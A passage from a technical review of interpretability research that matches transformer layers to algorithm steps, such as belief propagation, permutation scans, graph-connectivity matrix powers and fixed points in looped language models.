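In this example, the rank of A stays at 2 while its participation ratio (without centring) rises from 1.02 to 2. The relative update size of A stays between 0.29 and 0.33. A linear dimension curve based on the participation ratio would therefore rise steadily, and an update curve would be almost flat, although every layer performs the same step of the same algorithm.

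Lutz and colleagues compared the extracted update with the trained transformer after each of four layers. The mean squared difference per entry was at most 0.0005, and it was smaller in two other settings. This is a stricter test than comparing predictions because it covers all four blocks of the activation at every layer.

In one of the other two settings, attention could use only a few dimensions, and the network applied the same update to a random low-dimensional projection of A and B. In the second, each attention head could access only the columns stored on one of several simulated machines. Each machine ran the update on its own A and B, and the network averaged the results for C and D. Lutz and colleagues proved that the squaring phase occurs when all the data are in one place. With several machines, the guarantee is weaker and depends on how the columns are divided among them.

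Researchers disagree about what to call the algorithm, even when they know the full update. Earlier researchers found it in the regression case and named it GD++ because they saw it as gradient descent on data that the network first reshapes to speed up convergence. Lutz and colleagues object that the network reshapes the data and updates its answer together at every layer, and that nobody trained it to represent a parameter for gradient descent to adjust. They see the algorithm as closer to matrix inversion. Both descriptions give the same equations, so researchers can't choose between them by measuring the activations.

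*A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (2026) reports a related update in another trained transformer, whose error curve matched neither gradient descent nor conjugate gradient. Each layer approximately multiplies the example inputs and their outputs by the same matrix, which preserves the hidden relation between them. The median condition number of the examples' Gram matrix (the table of their dot products) fell from roughly 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer.

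### Examples that move with their class

*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to softmax attention and to classification. Each prompt contained 64 labelled points in seven dimensions and one unlabelled test point. Each of the three classes had a hidden direction, and a point belonged to the class whose direction it matched best. The transformers had one attention head per layer and no MLPs or normalisation.

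Ordinary training produced weights without visible structure. One reason is that a network can store its activations in arbitrary coordinates, which can change from layer to layer. The researchers therefore trained a second set of networks in which they randomly permuted the feature coordinates and the class labels before each layer's attention and reversed the permutation afterwards. A layer can then use only relations that these permutations leave unchanged, such as dot products between points. Under this constraint, two numbers were enough to approximate each combined weight matrix, or four per layer (α, γ, α′ and γ′).

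Let X hold the features of all points, including the test point, and let Y hold their label vectors, centred so that each adds up to zero. Xₑ and Yₑ contain only the labelled examples. Each layer first computes attention weights

P = softmax(αXXₑᵀ + γYYₑᵀ),

where the softmax makes each row add up to 1. It then applies a two-line update:

X ← X + α′PXₑ
Y ← Y + γ′PYₑ.

Every point thus receives a fraction of a weighted average of the examples, in both its features and its label. The weights are larger for examples with similar features or the same label. Lutz and colleagues set γ to 5 in their simulations. For any example at the first layer, another example of the same class therefore has 148 times as much weight as one of a different class with equally similar features. The average is almost entirely over the example's own class, so the classes move apart.

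The test point starts with a label vector of zeros, so only its features determine which examples it attends to at first. If its features resemble one class more than the others, the point moves toward that class and picks up some of its label, which strengthens the point's attention to the same examples in the next layer. Lutz and colleagues proved that, when the classes are separated well enough at the start, the test point's margin in favour of the correct class grows by a factor of at least 1 + α′ per layer.

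This update moves the examples themselves, whereas gradient descent would keep them fixed and improve a classifier. Comparing the update with the iterates of gradient descent or Newton's method would therefore not have shown how it works.

The evidence that trained networks follow this rule is good but less direct than the evidence for the masked matrix. The pictures of classes drifting apart come from simulations with constant parameters, but a trained network's parameters differ from layer to layer. The main checks compared outputs and their sensitivity to changes in the input. The constrained and ordinary networks assigned almost the same probabilities to the correct class (R² above 0.98 after averaging over training runs). The two-line update agreed less closely with the ordinary network (R² about 0.9).

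The rule also led to the correct prediction that, if points move with their class, unlabelled points should help the network find the classes. Lutz and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts with only eight labelled points, and its accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80% as they added up to 120 unlabelled points. The weights of networks trained on this task had the same structure as before.

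## Matching layers to message passing on tree-structured data

An algorithm that infers hidden structure produces different kinds of intermediate results, such as a guess about a phrase followed by a guess about the next word, whereas a numerical solver repeatedly refines a single answer. Researchers can therefore use the inference algorithm to predict what each layer should contain as well as how accurate it should be. They test these predictions on artificial languages whose hidden structure they know exactly.

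### Strings from a tree of rules

The random hierarchy model generates such a language. It starts with one symbol at the root of a tree, replaces it with a group of s symbols, replaces each of those with another group of s, and continues for L levels. The symbols at the bottom are the tokens, which are the network's only input. Each level has v possible symbols, and each symbol has m rules, which are the groups that can replace it. The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. Each group can come from only one symbol, its parent, and groups with the same parent are synonyms.

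A small example has L = 2, s = 2, m = 2 and v = 3. The hidden symbols A, B and C produce these pairs of tokens:

A → aa or bc
B → ab or ca
C → ac or cb

Three root symbols each produce two pairs of hidden symbols, giving the six pairs AB, AC, BA, BB, CA and CC. The language contains 24 of the 81 possible strings of four tokens. A language with four levels, 16 symbols and four rules per symbol has about 17 billion strings, so a network can't learn it by memorising examples.

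### Belief propagation by hand

Belief propagation computes exact probabilities for the hidden symbols and the missing tokens by passing messages along the branches of the tree. Each message is a list of numbers, one per symbol. Upward messages carry evidence from the observed tokens towards the root, and downward messages carry it back to the missing token. When every symbol has two children, the upward message for a parent p is

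u(p) = Σ u₁(x) u₂(y), summing over the rules p → xy,

where u₁ and u₂ are the messages from its left and right children. An observed token has a message of 1 for itself and 0 for everything else, and an unobserved one has 1/v for every symbol. The downward message for a right-hand child is

d(y) = Σ d(p) u₁(x), summing over all rules p → xy that end in y.

After each step, one can rescale the numbers to add up to 1.

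Suppose the string begins b, c, a, and the task is to predict the fourth token.

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | Which symbol produced "bc"? | A: 1, B: 0, C: 0 |
| Downward, first | Which symbol is the parent of the second pair? | A: 0, B: 1/2, C: 1/2 |
| Downward, second | Which token follows "a" in that pair? | a: 0, b: 1/2, c: 1/2 |

Only A produces "bc". The top rules allow AB and AC but not AA, so the second pair comes from B or C. B's only pair that starts with "a" is "ab", and C's is "ac". A predictor that used only the third token would give each of the three tokens a probability of 1/3. The first pair affects the prediction only through its hidden parent, so replacing it with its synonym "aa" would not change the prediction.

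### Swapping synonyms

The paper that introduced the random hierarchy model, *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, used synonyms to test what each layer of a convolutional network had computed. Its networks classified strings by their root symbol, which requires only the upward pass. For layer k and level l, the synonym sensitivity is

S(k, l) = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²,

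where f gives the activations of layer k, x′ is the string x with every group below level l replaced by a random synonym, and y is an unrelated string. A sensitivity of 0 means that the layer responds only to the groups' parents. A sensitivity of 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the activations as much as switching to another string.

In four-layer networks trained on a three-level language, level-1 swaps stopped mattering from layer 2 onwards, and in general level-l swaps stopped mattering from layer l + 1. The extra layer is needed because a single linear transformation of the input usually can't map all synonyms to the same result. Merging synonyms also reduces the dimension of the representation, which explains a falling dimension curve in this task.

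The test changes the input and needs no trained probe, so its result can't come from computation that a probe learned to do. But it shows only what a layer ignores. A convolutional network also tends towards this order by design, because its filters combine neighbouring positions first.

Networks learned this classification task from roughly n·mᴸ examples, where n is the number of classes. For n = m = 8 and L = 3, that is 4,096 of the 16.8 million strings. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, an L-layer convolutional network can learn such a language from about mᴸ examples if gradient descent trains one layer at a time. Each layer learns a usable substitute for one level of rules, since the labels alone don't generally determine the rules themselves.

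### One message step per layer

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to transformers that predict the next token. They asked whether belief propagation could explain why translations have similar activations in the middle layers of multilingual language models, a pattern that Shao and colleagues also found.

They created pairs of artificial languages that share the upper levels of the hierarchy but have different rules and symbols in the lower ones. To translate a sentence, one keeps the upper part of its tree and generates the lower part with the other language's rules. Their training data also included code-switching, in which each lower subtree had a small probability ε of appearing in the other language.

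Doshi and colleagues then built a theoretical network with no trained weights. Its activations are the messages of belief propagation, and each layer adds the next message. With L levels, there are L − 1 upward steps and L downward steps, or 2L − 1 in total. The network keeps upward messages until the downward pass has used them, then halves them at each later layer. Halving matched trained transformers better than immediate deletion did, plausibly because residual connections make it hard to remove anything at once.

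The table shows the network for L = 4. The upward and downward messages about level l are uₗ and dₗ, and the two languages share levels 2 and 3. The last column gives a rough measure of similarity, the share of the activation's squared length that comes from shared levels. It assumes that all messages start with equal length and excludes the observed token's own message.

| Layer | New message | Earlier messages still present | Shared part |
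|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ | none | 0 |
| 2 | u₂ | u₁ | 0.50 |
| 3 | u₃ | u₁, u₂ | 0.67 |
| 4 | d₃ | u₁, u₂, u₃/2 | 0.69 |
| 5 | d₂ | u₁, u₂/2, u₃/4 | 0.57 |
| 6 | d₁ | u₁/2, u₂/4, u₃/8 | 0.06 |
| 7 | d₀ (the prediction) | u₁/4, u₂/8, u₃/16 | 0.02 |

Translations should therefore look most alike in the middle layers. They never become identical, because predicting the next token still requires language-specific messages. If the languages share only level 3, the shared part still peaks at layer 4 but reaches only 0.38.

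### Nearest neighbours in two languages

To measure the similarity, Doshi and colleagues used Information Imbalance, which relies on nearest-neighbour ranks like those that Mahaut and Baroni compared between layers of vision models. Doshi and colleagues first averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. If r(n) is the rank in language B of sentence n's nearest neighbour in language A, and there are N sentences,

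Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) Σ r(n).

They averaged this with Δ(B→A). With their 2,048 translation pairs, an average rank of 100 gives 0.10. Unrelated representations have an average rank of about 1,024, which gives 1, so lower values mean greater similarity. The two sets of activations don't need to share coordinates or even come from the same network, and the theoretical network stores the two languages in perpendicular directions.

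The trained transformers had eight layers, and the languages had four levels, 16 symbols and four rules per symbol. With ε = 0.1, Information Imbalance was high near the input, fell to a minimum in the middle layers and rose again towards the output, as in the theoretical network. The minimum was lower when the languages shared more levels. Two transformers trained separately, one on each language, produced a similar curve. OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained language model, also produced a similar curve on English and Polish sentences.

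The curve alone is weak evidence for belief propagation, because any network that turned words into shared concepts and back again would produce a similar one. Shao and colleagues proposed such a sequence for language models without specifying an algorithm. The effect of training set size is more specific. With few examples, transformers learn only the lower levels of rules, and a theoretical network limited to those levels shows no similarity until it reaches the first shared level. In the trained transformers, similarity also appeared only with enough data, although it grew more smoothly than the stepwise increase in the theory.

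Doshi and colleagues also looked for the messages themselves by fitting linear maps from each transformer layer to each layer of the theoretical network, much as others had compared layers with a solver's iterates. The transformer layers accurately predicted the messages they were expected to hold, and the pattern of errors resembled the one obtained by predicting one theoretical layer from another. The second comparison matters because the theoretical layers overlap, so one can partly predict its neighbours even if the transformer runs on a different schedule. This is the study's most direct evidence of a match, but a linear map can also recover information that a network never uses.

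The agreement is less exact for rare languages, where the effect has the same direction but a different size. In the synthetic data, the lowest Information Imbalance fell roughly as the 0.5 power of the rarer language's share of the training set. Earlier measurements on a multilingual language model gave a power of about 0.2, using a language's online presence as a proxy for its share of the data.

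### Shorter schedules for the same inference

When every string has a tree of the same shape, the position of the next token determines which upward messages matter. One final block can therefore combine them, and the network doesn't need a separate layer for each downward step. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* describes such a construction, in which early layers collect local patterns and later layers combine them into a summary for the prediction. It reports that trained transformers closely match this construction. For a tree with L levels, Doshi and colleagues count L + 1 steps for the shortcut. With four levels, that is five steps, compared with seven for the full procedure.

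The two schedules give the same prediction, so accuracy can't distinguish them. But similarity between languages is greatest in the middle layers for the full procedure and at the next-to-last layer for the shortcut. Doshi and colleagues trained transformers with many combinations of code-switching rate and training-set size, and recorded the layer with the lowest Information Imbalance. The networks resembled the shortcut when trained without code-switching, and the full procedure when trained with enough code-switching and enough data. This is probably because a network trained on mixed sentences has to work out which language's rules apply to each subtree, which makes an explicit downward pass more useful.

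Doshi and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 for their main experiments because transformers consistently followed the full procedure at that value, so the good fit there doesn't show that transformers generally follow it. The transition is better evidence, because the same architecture moves between two predicted patterns as the data change. The transition also occurred at roughly the point where a linear probe trained on one language began to work on the other, so the data may have changed both how the network stores shared symbols and the order in which it computes them.

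A third schedule is shorter still. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to fill in a masked token in 16-token strings generated by a four-level binary tree. Unlike next-token predictors, these transformers could attend to tokens on both sides of the mask. A complete upward and downward pass takes ten steps by their count, but four layers were enough. To explain how, they constructed a four-layer transformer that does both passes at once, using extra memory in each token's vector. They don't claim that the trained network follows this construction exactly.

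Their probes did find the expected order going up the tree. A small trained network could recover a token's ancestors from that token's vector alone, up to about the level that matched the layer number, and did worse on higher ones. Attention also widened through the layers, from neighbouring pairs to larger groups.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also compared errors, a stricter test than comparing accuracy. They trained classifiers on data with some long-range correlations removed, then tested them on strings with all correlations intact. Belief propagation with the same incomplete assumptions is not optimal on these strings, and the transformers matched its accuracy. In the masked-token task, the predicted probabilities stayed strongly correlated with the exact ones even on completely random strings, though with more scatter. Liu and colleagues' regression transformers failed a comparable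 test when the outputs were larger than in training. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' results are good evidence that the network computes nearly the same function as belief propagation, but they do not show in which layers it does so.

### When the tree's shape is unknown

In ordinary language, a reader has to work out where each phrase begins and ends. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) adds this difficulty to the random hierarchy model by letting each symbol produce either two or three others. The tokens "abc" might then come from one three-symbol rule, or "bc" might come from a two-symbol rule while "a" belongs to the previous group. Belief propagation on a fixed tree can't handle this ambiguity, but its generalisation, the inside–outside algorithm, can because it computes upward messages for every possible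 span of tokens. Some spans appear to come from hidden symbols that aren't there, and the downward pass uses the rest of the sentence to rule these out.

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers to predict the last token of such strings. The language had three levels and 1,872 possible tree shapes. The test strings all came from the tree shape in which every symbol has three children, which accounts for about one in 8,000 training strings.

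In networks with 6 and 12 layers, linear probes could decode a hidden symbol just below the root from the middle layer onwards. Probes for the missing token improved through the second half of the network until they were close to the best possible prediction. These results are consistent with messages passing up the tree and then back down. Doshi and colleagues also found a pattern consistent with this in their own languages with variable trees, where translations were most similar at intermediate layers.

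In a three-layer network trained only on the fixed three-way tree, a probe after layer k gave the best prediction possible with k levels of rules. The prediction therefore improved at every layer, instead of mainly in the second half as in the other networks. This difference suggests that uncertainty about the tree leads to a separate downward pass. However, the fixed-tree network was also shallower, with 3 layers instead of 6 or 12.

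Parley couldn't remove this difference by using three layers for both languages, because three-layer networks never reached the best possible prediction on variable trees, even when they were wider and trained for much longer. Parley conjectures that the minimum is L + 1 layers, which is four here. Networks with six layers trained better and more reliably, and those with 12 had almost the same training curve as those with six.

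### Stretching

Doshi and colleagues trained transformers of several depths on the same languages and found that the whole Information Imbalance profile widened in deeper networks. The minimum stayed near the middle, and the rise and fall spread over more layers. If the extra layers had done nothing, the minimum would have stayed at the same layer number. The networks stretched, meaning that they spread a fixed number of algorithm steps over however many layers they had. Parley's networks fit the same description, since the upward part took up about half the depth with either 6 or 12 layers. By contrast, the layers before the tunnel in Masarczyk and colleagues' perceptron did not stretch.

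Stretching makes it impossible to count an algorithm's steps from a smooth profile. A 14-layer network might use two layers for each of seven messages, or it might compute parts of several messages in every layer, and the Information Imbalance could look the same in both cases. Even the main comparison matched eight trained layers to seven theoretical ones, so the correspondence was not one to one. Researchers should therefore match layers to steps by relative depth, or check the order in which messages become readable.

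Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that transformers with fewer than four layers could also reach the best possible accuracy at identifying the root of a four-level tree. Three-layer transformers needed only slightly more data than four-layer ones, while single-layer transformers needed far more. A single transformer block may therefore be able to do more than one step of the algorithm.

### Subtracting what the previous layer predicts

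The theoretical network also suggests a way to refine the update as a measurement. During the upward pass, each layer adds a more abstract message but keeps the earlier, language-specific ones. Doshi and colleagues isolate the new part by fitting a linear prediction of each layer from the one before and keeping what is left over:

r(k) = h(k) − [W h(k−1) + b].

They fit one matrix W and one vector b per layer, shared by all tokens, and call r(k) the "layerwise novelty".

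The ordinary update subtracts the previous activation unchanged, so it differs from the novelty whenever a block rescales or rotates old content. Suppose a block receives (x, 0) and returns (x/2, z), where z is new and has no linear relation to x. The update is (−x/2, z), which still contains x, while the novelty is (0, z).

If the theory is right, novelty should make translations look more alike in the first half of the network, where the new messages are the ones that translations share. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in both the theoretical network and the trained transformers. In the later layers, novelty made translations look less alike, because it removed shared information that the network was carrying forward.

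They then tested the prediction on Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences and their Romanian and Polish translations. Novelty gave lower Information Imbalance than the full activations at most layers. The result generally held at intermediate layers for a third model, EuroLLM-9B, and for German and Finnish. The ordinary update improved similarity less consistently than novelty did.

This successful prediction about pretrained models supports the idea that their middle layers add content shared between languages while keeping surface details. It isn't evidence for belief propagation in particular, since any algorithm that built shared content on top of stored surface details would lead to the same prediction.

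Novelty can also miss computation. In the network that adds eight numbers in pairs, every partial sum is a linear function of the previous activation, so the novelty is zero in all three rounds. In a transformer, novelty can also overstate computation. The linear prediction uses only the same token's previous activation, so information that attention copies from another token can count as new.

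## Matching layers to discrete algorithms and to repeated blocks

Stretching makes it hard to tell a five-step algorithm from a seven-step one. Algorithms are easier to distinguish when their step counts are very different. For example, processing 100 items one at a time takes about 100 steps, while repeatedly combining them in pairs takes seven. Looped networks, which apply the same block several times, also help because the researcher sets the number of repetitions and can read out an answer after each one.

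### Eight permutations in three rounds

A permutation is an instruction for reordering objects. For example, 231 means "take the second object, then the third, then the first", which turns ABC into BCA. Given a sequence of permutations, the task is to work out the order of the objects after each one. Applying the permutations in a different order can change the result, but grouping them differently can't, so (ab)(cd) equals ((ab)c)d.

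A parallel scan uses this freedom. In the first round, each position combines the permutation just before it with its own. In the second round, it combines the result from two positions back with its own, and in the third, the result from four positions back. A position with nothing that far back keeps its current result.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
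| Input | 213 | 132 | 213 | 231 | 132 | 321 | 312 | 132 |
| After round 1 | 213 | 231 | 312 | 132 | 213 | 231 | 132 | 321 |
| After round 2 | 213 | 231 | 321 | 213 | 132 | 321 | 231 | 132 |
| After round 3 | 213 | 231 | 321 | 213 | 231 | 132 | 213 | 231 |

Position 8 first combines 312 and 132 to get 321. It then combines this with 231 from position 6 to get 132, the result for the last four inputs. Finally, it combines that with 213 from position 4, the result for the first four inputs, to get 231. Position 2 has its final answer after one round, positions 3 and 4 after two, and the last four positions after three.

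Dimension and update size would reveal little here. If the inputs are random and independent, every position holds a uniformly random permutation after every round, so the dimension never changes with a fixed encoding. At position 8, each round replaces one permutation with an unrelated one, so the average update is equally large in all three rounds.

### Four candidate algorithms

Li, Guo and Andreas tested whether language models use the parallel scan or one of three alternatives in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). In prefix patching, their main method, they ran a model on a sequence with its first permutation changed, and at one layer they replaced the activations of the first t tokens with those from the original sequence. If the model then gave the original answer, the activations of those t tokens held everything the later layers still needed from the first permutation.

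In the eight-permutation example, restoring the first token is enough at the input. After round 1, the final answer depends on the first permutation through position 2, so one has to restore two tokens. The number rises to four after round 2 and to all eight after round 3. Each algorithm should produce a different pattern across layers and positions.

| Algorithm | Shortest prefix that restores the answer after layer l | What probes should find |
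|---|---|---|
| Sequential: one permutation per layer | l + 1 tokens | The number of solved positions grows by one per layer |
| Parallel: a circuit of fixed depth | One token until the circuit has finished, then the whole sequence | All positions solved after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative: the parallel scan | 2^l tokens | The number of solved positions doubles at each layer |
| Parity first, then a scan | 2^l tokens if both sequences have the same parity, otherwise the whole sequence once the model has computed parity | Parity readable early, with the full answer following as in a scan |

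A permutation's parity is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. Six of the eight inputs in the example are odd, so the final order must be even, which leaves only 123, 231 and 312. The number of odd permutations doesn't depend on the sequence they come in, so a network can count them all in a fixed number of layers. A scan then only has to choose among the remaining orders.

### Associative and parity-first models

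Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations each, for three and for five objects. They fine-tuned language models, mainly the 12-layer Pythia-160M, to predict the objects' order after every permutation. Some models matched the associative pattern and others the parity-first pattern, even when their training runs differed only in the order of the data. Probing and patching always gave the same classification of a model.

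No model used the sequential algorithm, which is unsurprising because a 12-layer model that composed one permutation per layer would solve only the first 13 positions. The models could have used the parallel algorithm for three objects, where a fixed-depth circuit exists, but none matched its pattern.

Attention differed between the two types of model. In a parity-first model for three objects, one early head attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. The highest figure in the corresponding associative model was 3%. At about the second layer of the parity-first models, a probe for the final order gave the correct answer a probability of about one third, which is what parity alone would allow, because three of the six orders share each parity.

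In some of the associative models, a linear probe couldn't read parity at any layer, although another linear probe could read the final order, which determines parity. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that a network lacks the information.

Earlier training influenced which algorithm a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-first algorithm. Training a model on parity prediction before the main task also pushed it towards that algorithm. Models that learned the associative algorithm usually generalised better to longer sequences.

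Li and colleagues describe these patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for each algorithm. The doubling pattern rules out the other candidates on the list, but it doesn't show that each layer performs exactly one round. The models had 12 layers, but a scan of 100 permutations takes only seven rounds.

### Tripling the reach in a graph

Deciding whether two nodes of a graph are connected is another task whose rounds can be counted. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes. With 1s also on the diagonal, each entry of Aᵏ counts the k-step walks between two nodes, where a step may stay in place. The entry is therefore positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k edges apart. On a chain of ten nodes, A links neighbours, A³ links nodes up to three edges apart, and A⁹ links the two ends.

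Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, showed how attention can compute these powers. They analysed a simplified transformer that appends each layer's output to the activation instead of adding it. The activation matrix starts as h = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix. With the simplest weights, the first layer computes, up to a constant factor,

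(h hᵀ) h = (I + A²)[I, A] = [I + A², A + A³].

The highest power triples at every layer, as in the linear-attention models that Giannou and colleagues trained. Other methods would raise it more slowly.

| Method | Reach at the input | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more edge per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Squaring the matrix | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Tripling the power | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

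Ye and colleagues proved that L layers are enough for every graph with a diameter of at most 3^L, where diameter means the longest shortest path within any connected part of the graph. They also proved that, with non-negative weights and enough nodes, the model always fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1.

Trained networks reached the same limits, even without a constraint keeping their weights non-negative. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate for connected pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks for pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9. These limits fit tripling much better than the two slower methods, but a limit measured at the output doesn't show how far the first layer reaches.

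### When the training graphs are too large

A network that can run the algorithm may still learn something else. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The ends of each chain are nine edges apart, which is within the reach of two layers.

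The cause was a shortcut based on how many edges each node has. The theory assumes that weights are non-negative and that the network treats all nodes alike regardless of label. Under these assumptions, each layer's weights split into two parts. One part combines information only between nodes that share neighbours, and so computes powers of A. The other sums over the whole graph, giving an output that depends on the number of edges at each node. This second part predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many edges, which often works on random graphs but fails on a graph made of two separate groups in which every node is linked to all the others in its group.

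The training data determine whether the network relies on the matrix powers or the shortcut. Disconnected graphs penalise the shortcut because it predicts connections that don't exist. Connected graphs whose diameter exceeds the network's limit reward it, because the matrix powers can't link their most distant nodes.

When Ye and colleagues removed those larger graphs from the training data, the algorithmic part accounted for nearly all of the squared weights in a one-layer model. Standard two-layer transformers trained in the same way succeeded on the two chains. Including a small share of larger graphs did little harm, but models trained only on graphs well below the limit could not handle longer paths. Two networks with the same architecture and near-perfect test accuracy can therefore use different methods, and only one of them has layers that can be matched to an algorithm's rounds.

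### Eight steps in six loops

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, tested whether repetitions that use the same weights each perform the same round, as one would expect. They used walks through graphs where every node has exactly one edge in and one edge out. Given the edges, a starting node and a number of steps, the network had to name the final node.

The networks repeated a two-layer block eight or six times. Training used walks of one to eight steps and scored only the answer after the last loop. Testing used eight-step walks on ten-node cycles and applied the final read-out after every loop. The table gives the change in the most common prediction from one loop to the next, starting with the second loop because the first has no earlier prediction to compare with.

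| Loops | Number of networks | Nodes advanced per loop, from loop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 of 12 | 1 every time |
| 8 | 2 of 12 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 1 of 12 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 1 of 12 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 7, 0, 0 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |

Some networks took one step per loop, some took two and then stopped, and others changed speed along the way, so tied weights do not guarantee that each loop runs the same algorithm. The table summarises predictions over 5,120 test cases per network, and individual walks may have progressed differently. Progress also wraps around the cycle, so an advance of seven nodes could be a move back by three. A zero means only that the read-out stayed the same, because the block could still have changed the activation in ways the read-out doesn't detect.

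Wu and colleagues then showed that the activation entering a loop can determine what the loop does. They froze a six-loop network and trained a linear map to adjust its activations before one extra loop. One version of the map made the loop advance one node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without the map. Another version made the same loop advance two nodes in 98.2% of cases. The map acts on each token separately, so it can't look up edges, and the frozen block has to do the lookup.

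Attention accounted for much of the choice between one-step and two-step answers. When the researchers copied the second layer's attention weights from a two-step run into a one-step run, the share of two-step answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%, averaged over three networks. This confirms that one reused block can contain several computations, also a concern for the surrogates that Jacobs and colleagues built for vision transformers.

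The available steps depended on how the networks were trained. In each of five matched pairs, one network had to name the correct node after every loop, while the other had to be right only at the end. With a trained map, the first group could advance one node in 100% of cases but two nodes in only 13.2%. The second group could advance one node in 66.5% of cases and two nodes in 50.5%.

### A frontier instead of a scan

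Looped networks can also compose permutations, but they seem to do it differently from the models Li and colleagues studied. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that looped networks solve the positions from left to right, solving a nearly constant number of additional positions per loop. They call the edge of the solved part the computation frontier.

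The frontier advanced just fast enough to solve every position within the number of loops used in training. For permutations of four objects, networks trained with twice as many loops as inputs solved 0.51 positions per loop. Networks trained with as many loops as inputs solved 1.00 per loop, those with half as many solved 2.00, and those with a quarter as many solved 4.00.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with about log₂ n + 3 loops for n inputs, which would be enough for a parallel scan. These networks still used a frontier, which advanced about two positions per loop, and they ran out of loops on long inputs. For 32 inputs, the smallest networks had an average accuracy of 0.69 after the 8 loops allowed in training, 0.97 after 16 loops, and 0.78 after 48.

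The researchers attribute the use of a frontier to weight tying. With the same number of parameters, their control networks with untied weights did worse on long inputs. However, the evidence that ordinary transformers use scans comes from other studies.

### A fixed point for every layer

Looped language models repeat a group of several layers before producing each token. If the whole group no longer changes its input, the activation has reached a fixed point. For three layers B₁, B₂ and B₃, this means that

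B₃(B₂(B₁(X))) = X.

Let Y = B₁(X). Applying B₁ to both sides of B₃(B₂(B₁(X))) = X gives B₁(B₃(B₂(Y))) = Y, so Y is a fixed point of the cycle that starts one layer later. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* points out that each layer can therefore have its own fixed point, and the activation keeps moving through the same closed path.

We therefore need to distinguish the update within a cycle, which is the change from one layer to the next, from the change between cycles, which compares the same layer in successive cycles. Suppose that the three fixed points form a triangle whose corners are one unit from the origin, and that the distance to them halves every cycle. The change between cycles could then be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, while each move within a cycle stays near 1.73, the triangle's side length. The network converges even though every layer still makes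 a large update, because these updates cancel over a full cycle.

The study ran four models for up to 128 loops on school mathematics problems. Huginn-0125, Parcae and a version of Llama retrofitted with loops all approached fixed points quickly. A few tokens in Huginn (about 0.02% without a system prompt) moved in repeating orbits or kept drifting instead. The fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting away from its earlier activations.

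Feeding the original input back into every loop seems to help convergence. Three of the models do this, but Ouro does not. In randomly initialised networks, removing this input made every tested design unstable, and adding it stabilised most of them, though not Ouro's.

### The same stages in every loop

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* also measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, using a score that is 0 if every token attends to a single token and 1 if it attends equally to itself and all earlier ones. The scores rose and fell in a similar pattern within each loop, and in three of the models it resembled the pattern across an entire ordinary network. The correlation with a comparable ordinary model was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro, but −0.24 for Huginn.

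The match for the retrofitted Llama is unsurprising, because its layers come from an ordinary Llama. Parcae and Ouro are better evidence, since they were trained with loops from the start. Huginn normalises its residual stream after every layer, which may prevent the massive activations that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues linked to stages in ordinary models. In the retrofitted Llama, removing the MLP output that creates these activations disrupted the familiar pattern.

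Other measurements gave similar results. Probes for multiple-choice answers were generally most accurate in the middle of a loop, and the logit lens became more accurate towards the end. In Ouro's later loops, logit-lens accuracy first fell and then recovered. The early layers seem to convert the activation out of a prediction-like form before the model processes it again.

Repetition in the late loops partly follows from convergence. The study proves that, because every loop uses the same layers, attention weights change little between loops if the activations change little. The resemblance to ordinary networks needs a separate explanation.

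These repeated stages are consistent with the varied steps in the graph walks, because a stage can repeat while its intermediate result changes. For example, an attention head can look up the edge from node 3 in one loop and the edge from node 7 in the next, with the same attention spread both times.

When the researchers ran the models for more loops than in training, the pattern stayed constant in the retrofitted Llama but drifted in Ouro. To isolate the effect of stability, they trained small Parcae models in which a single number controlled how much of the activation carried over between loops. With this number set to 0.25, the stages and prediction quality did not degrade beyond the 16 loops allowed in training. At 1.0, the activations kept growing, the stages drifted and predictions got worse.

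### Convergence or idleness

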